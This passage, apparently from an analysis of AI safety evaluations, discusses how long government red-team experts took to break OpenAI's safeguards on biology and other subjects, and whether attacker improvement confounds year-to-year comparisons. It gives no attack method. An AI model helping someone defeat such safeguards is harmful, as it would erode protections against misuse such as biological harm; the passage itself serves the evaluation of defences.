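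For biology, the first reading has more support. Public attacks alone could no longer break at least one leading system, and government experts who repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards thought the safeguards had improved. This doesn't extend to other subjects, where the same experts sometimes needed only minutes. Even for biology, seven hours is a single working day for someone with the right skills, so the protection depends heavily on how few people have those skills and whether the developer notices their attempts.

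The attackers are also improving. Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress, and he thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers. If the attackers were better in 2025 than in 2024, comparing their times in those years understates how much the safeguards improved. They may also be able to break the same system faster today than in 2025. The institute could separate the effect of better attacks from that of better safeguards by having its current experts attack an old system and a new one under the same conditions, but it has published no such comparison.
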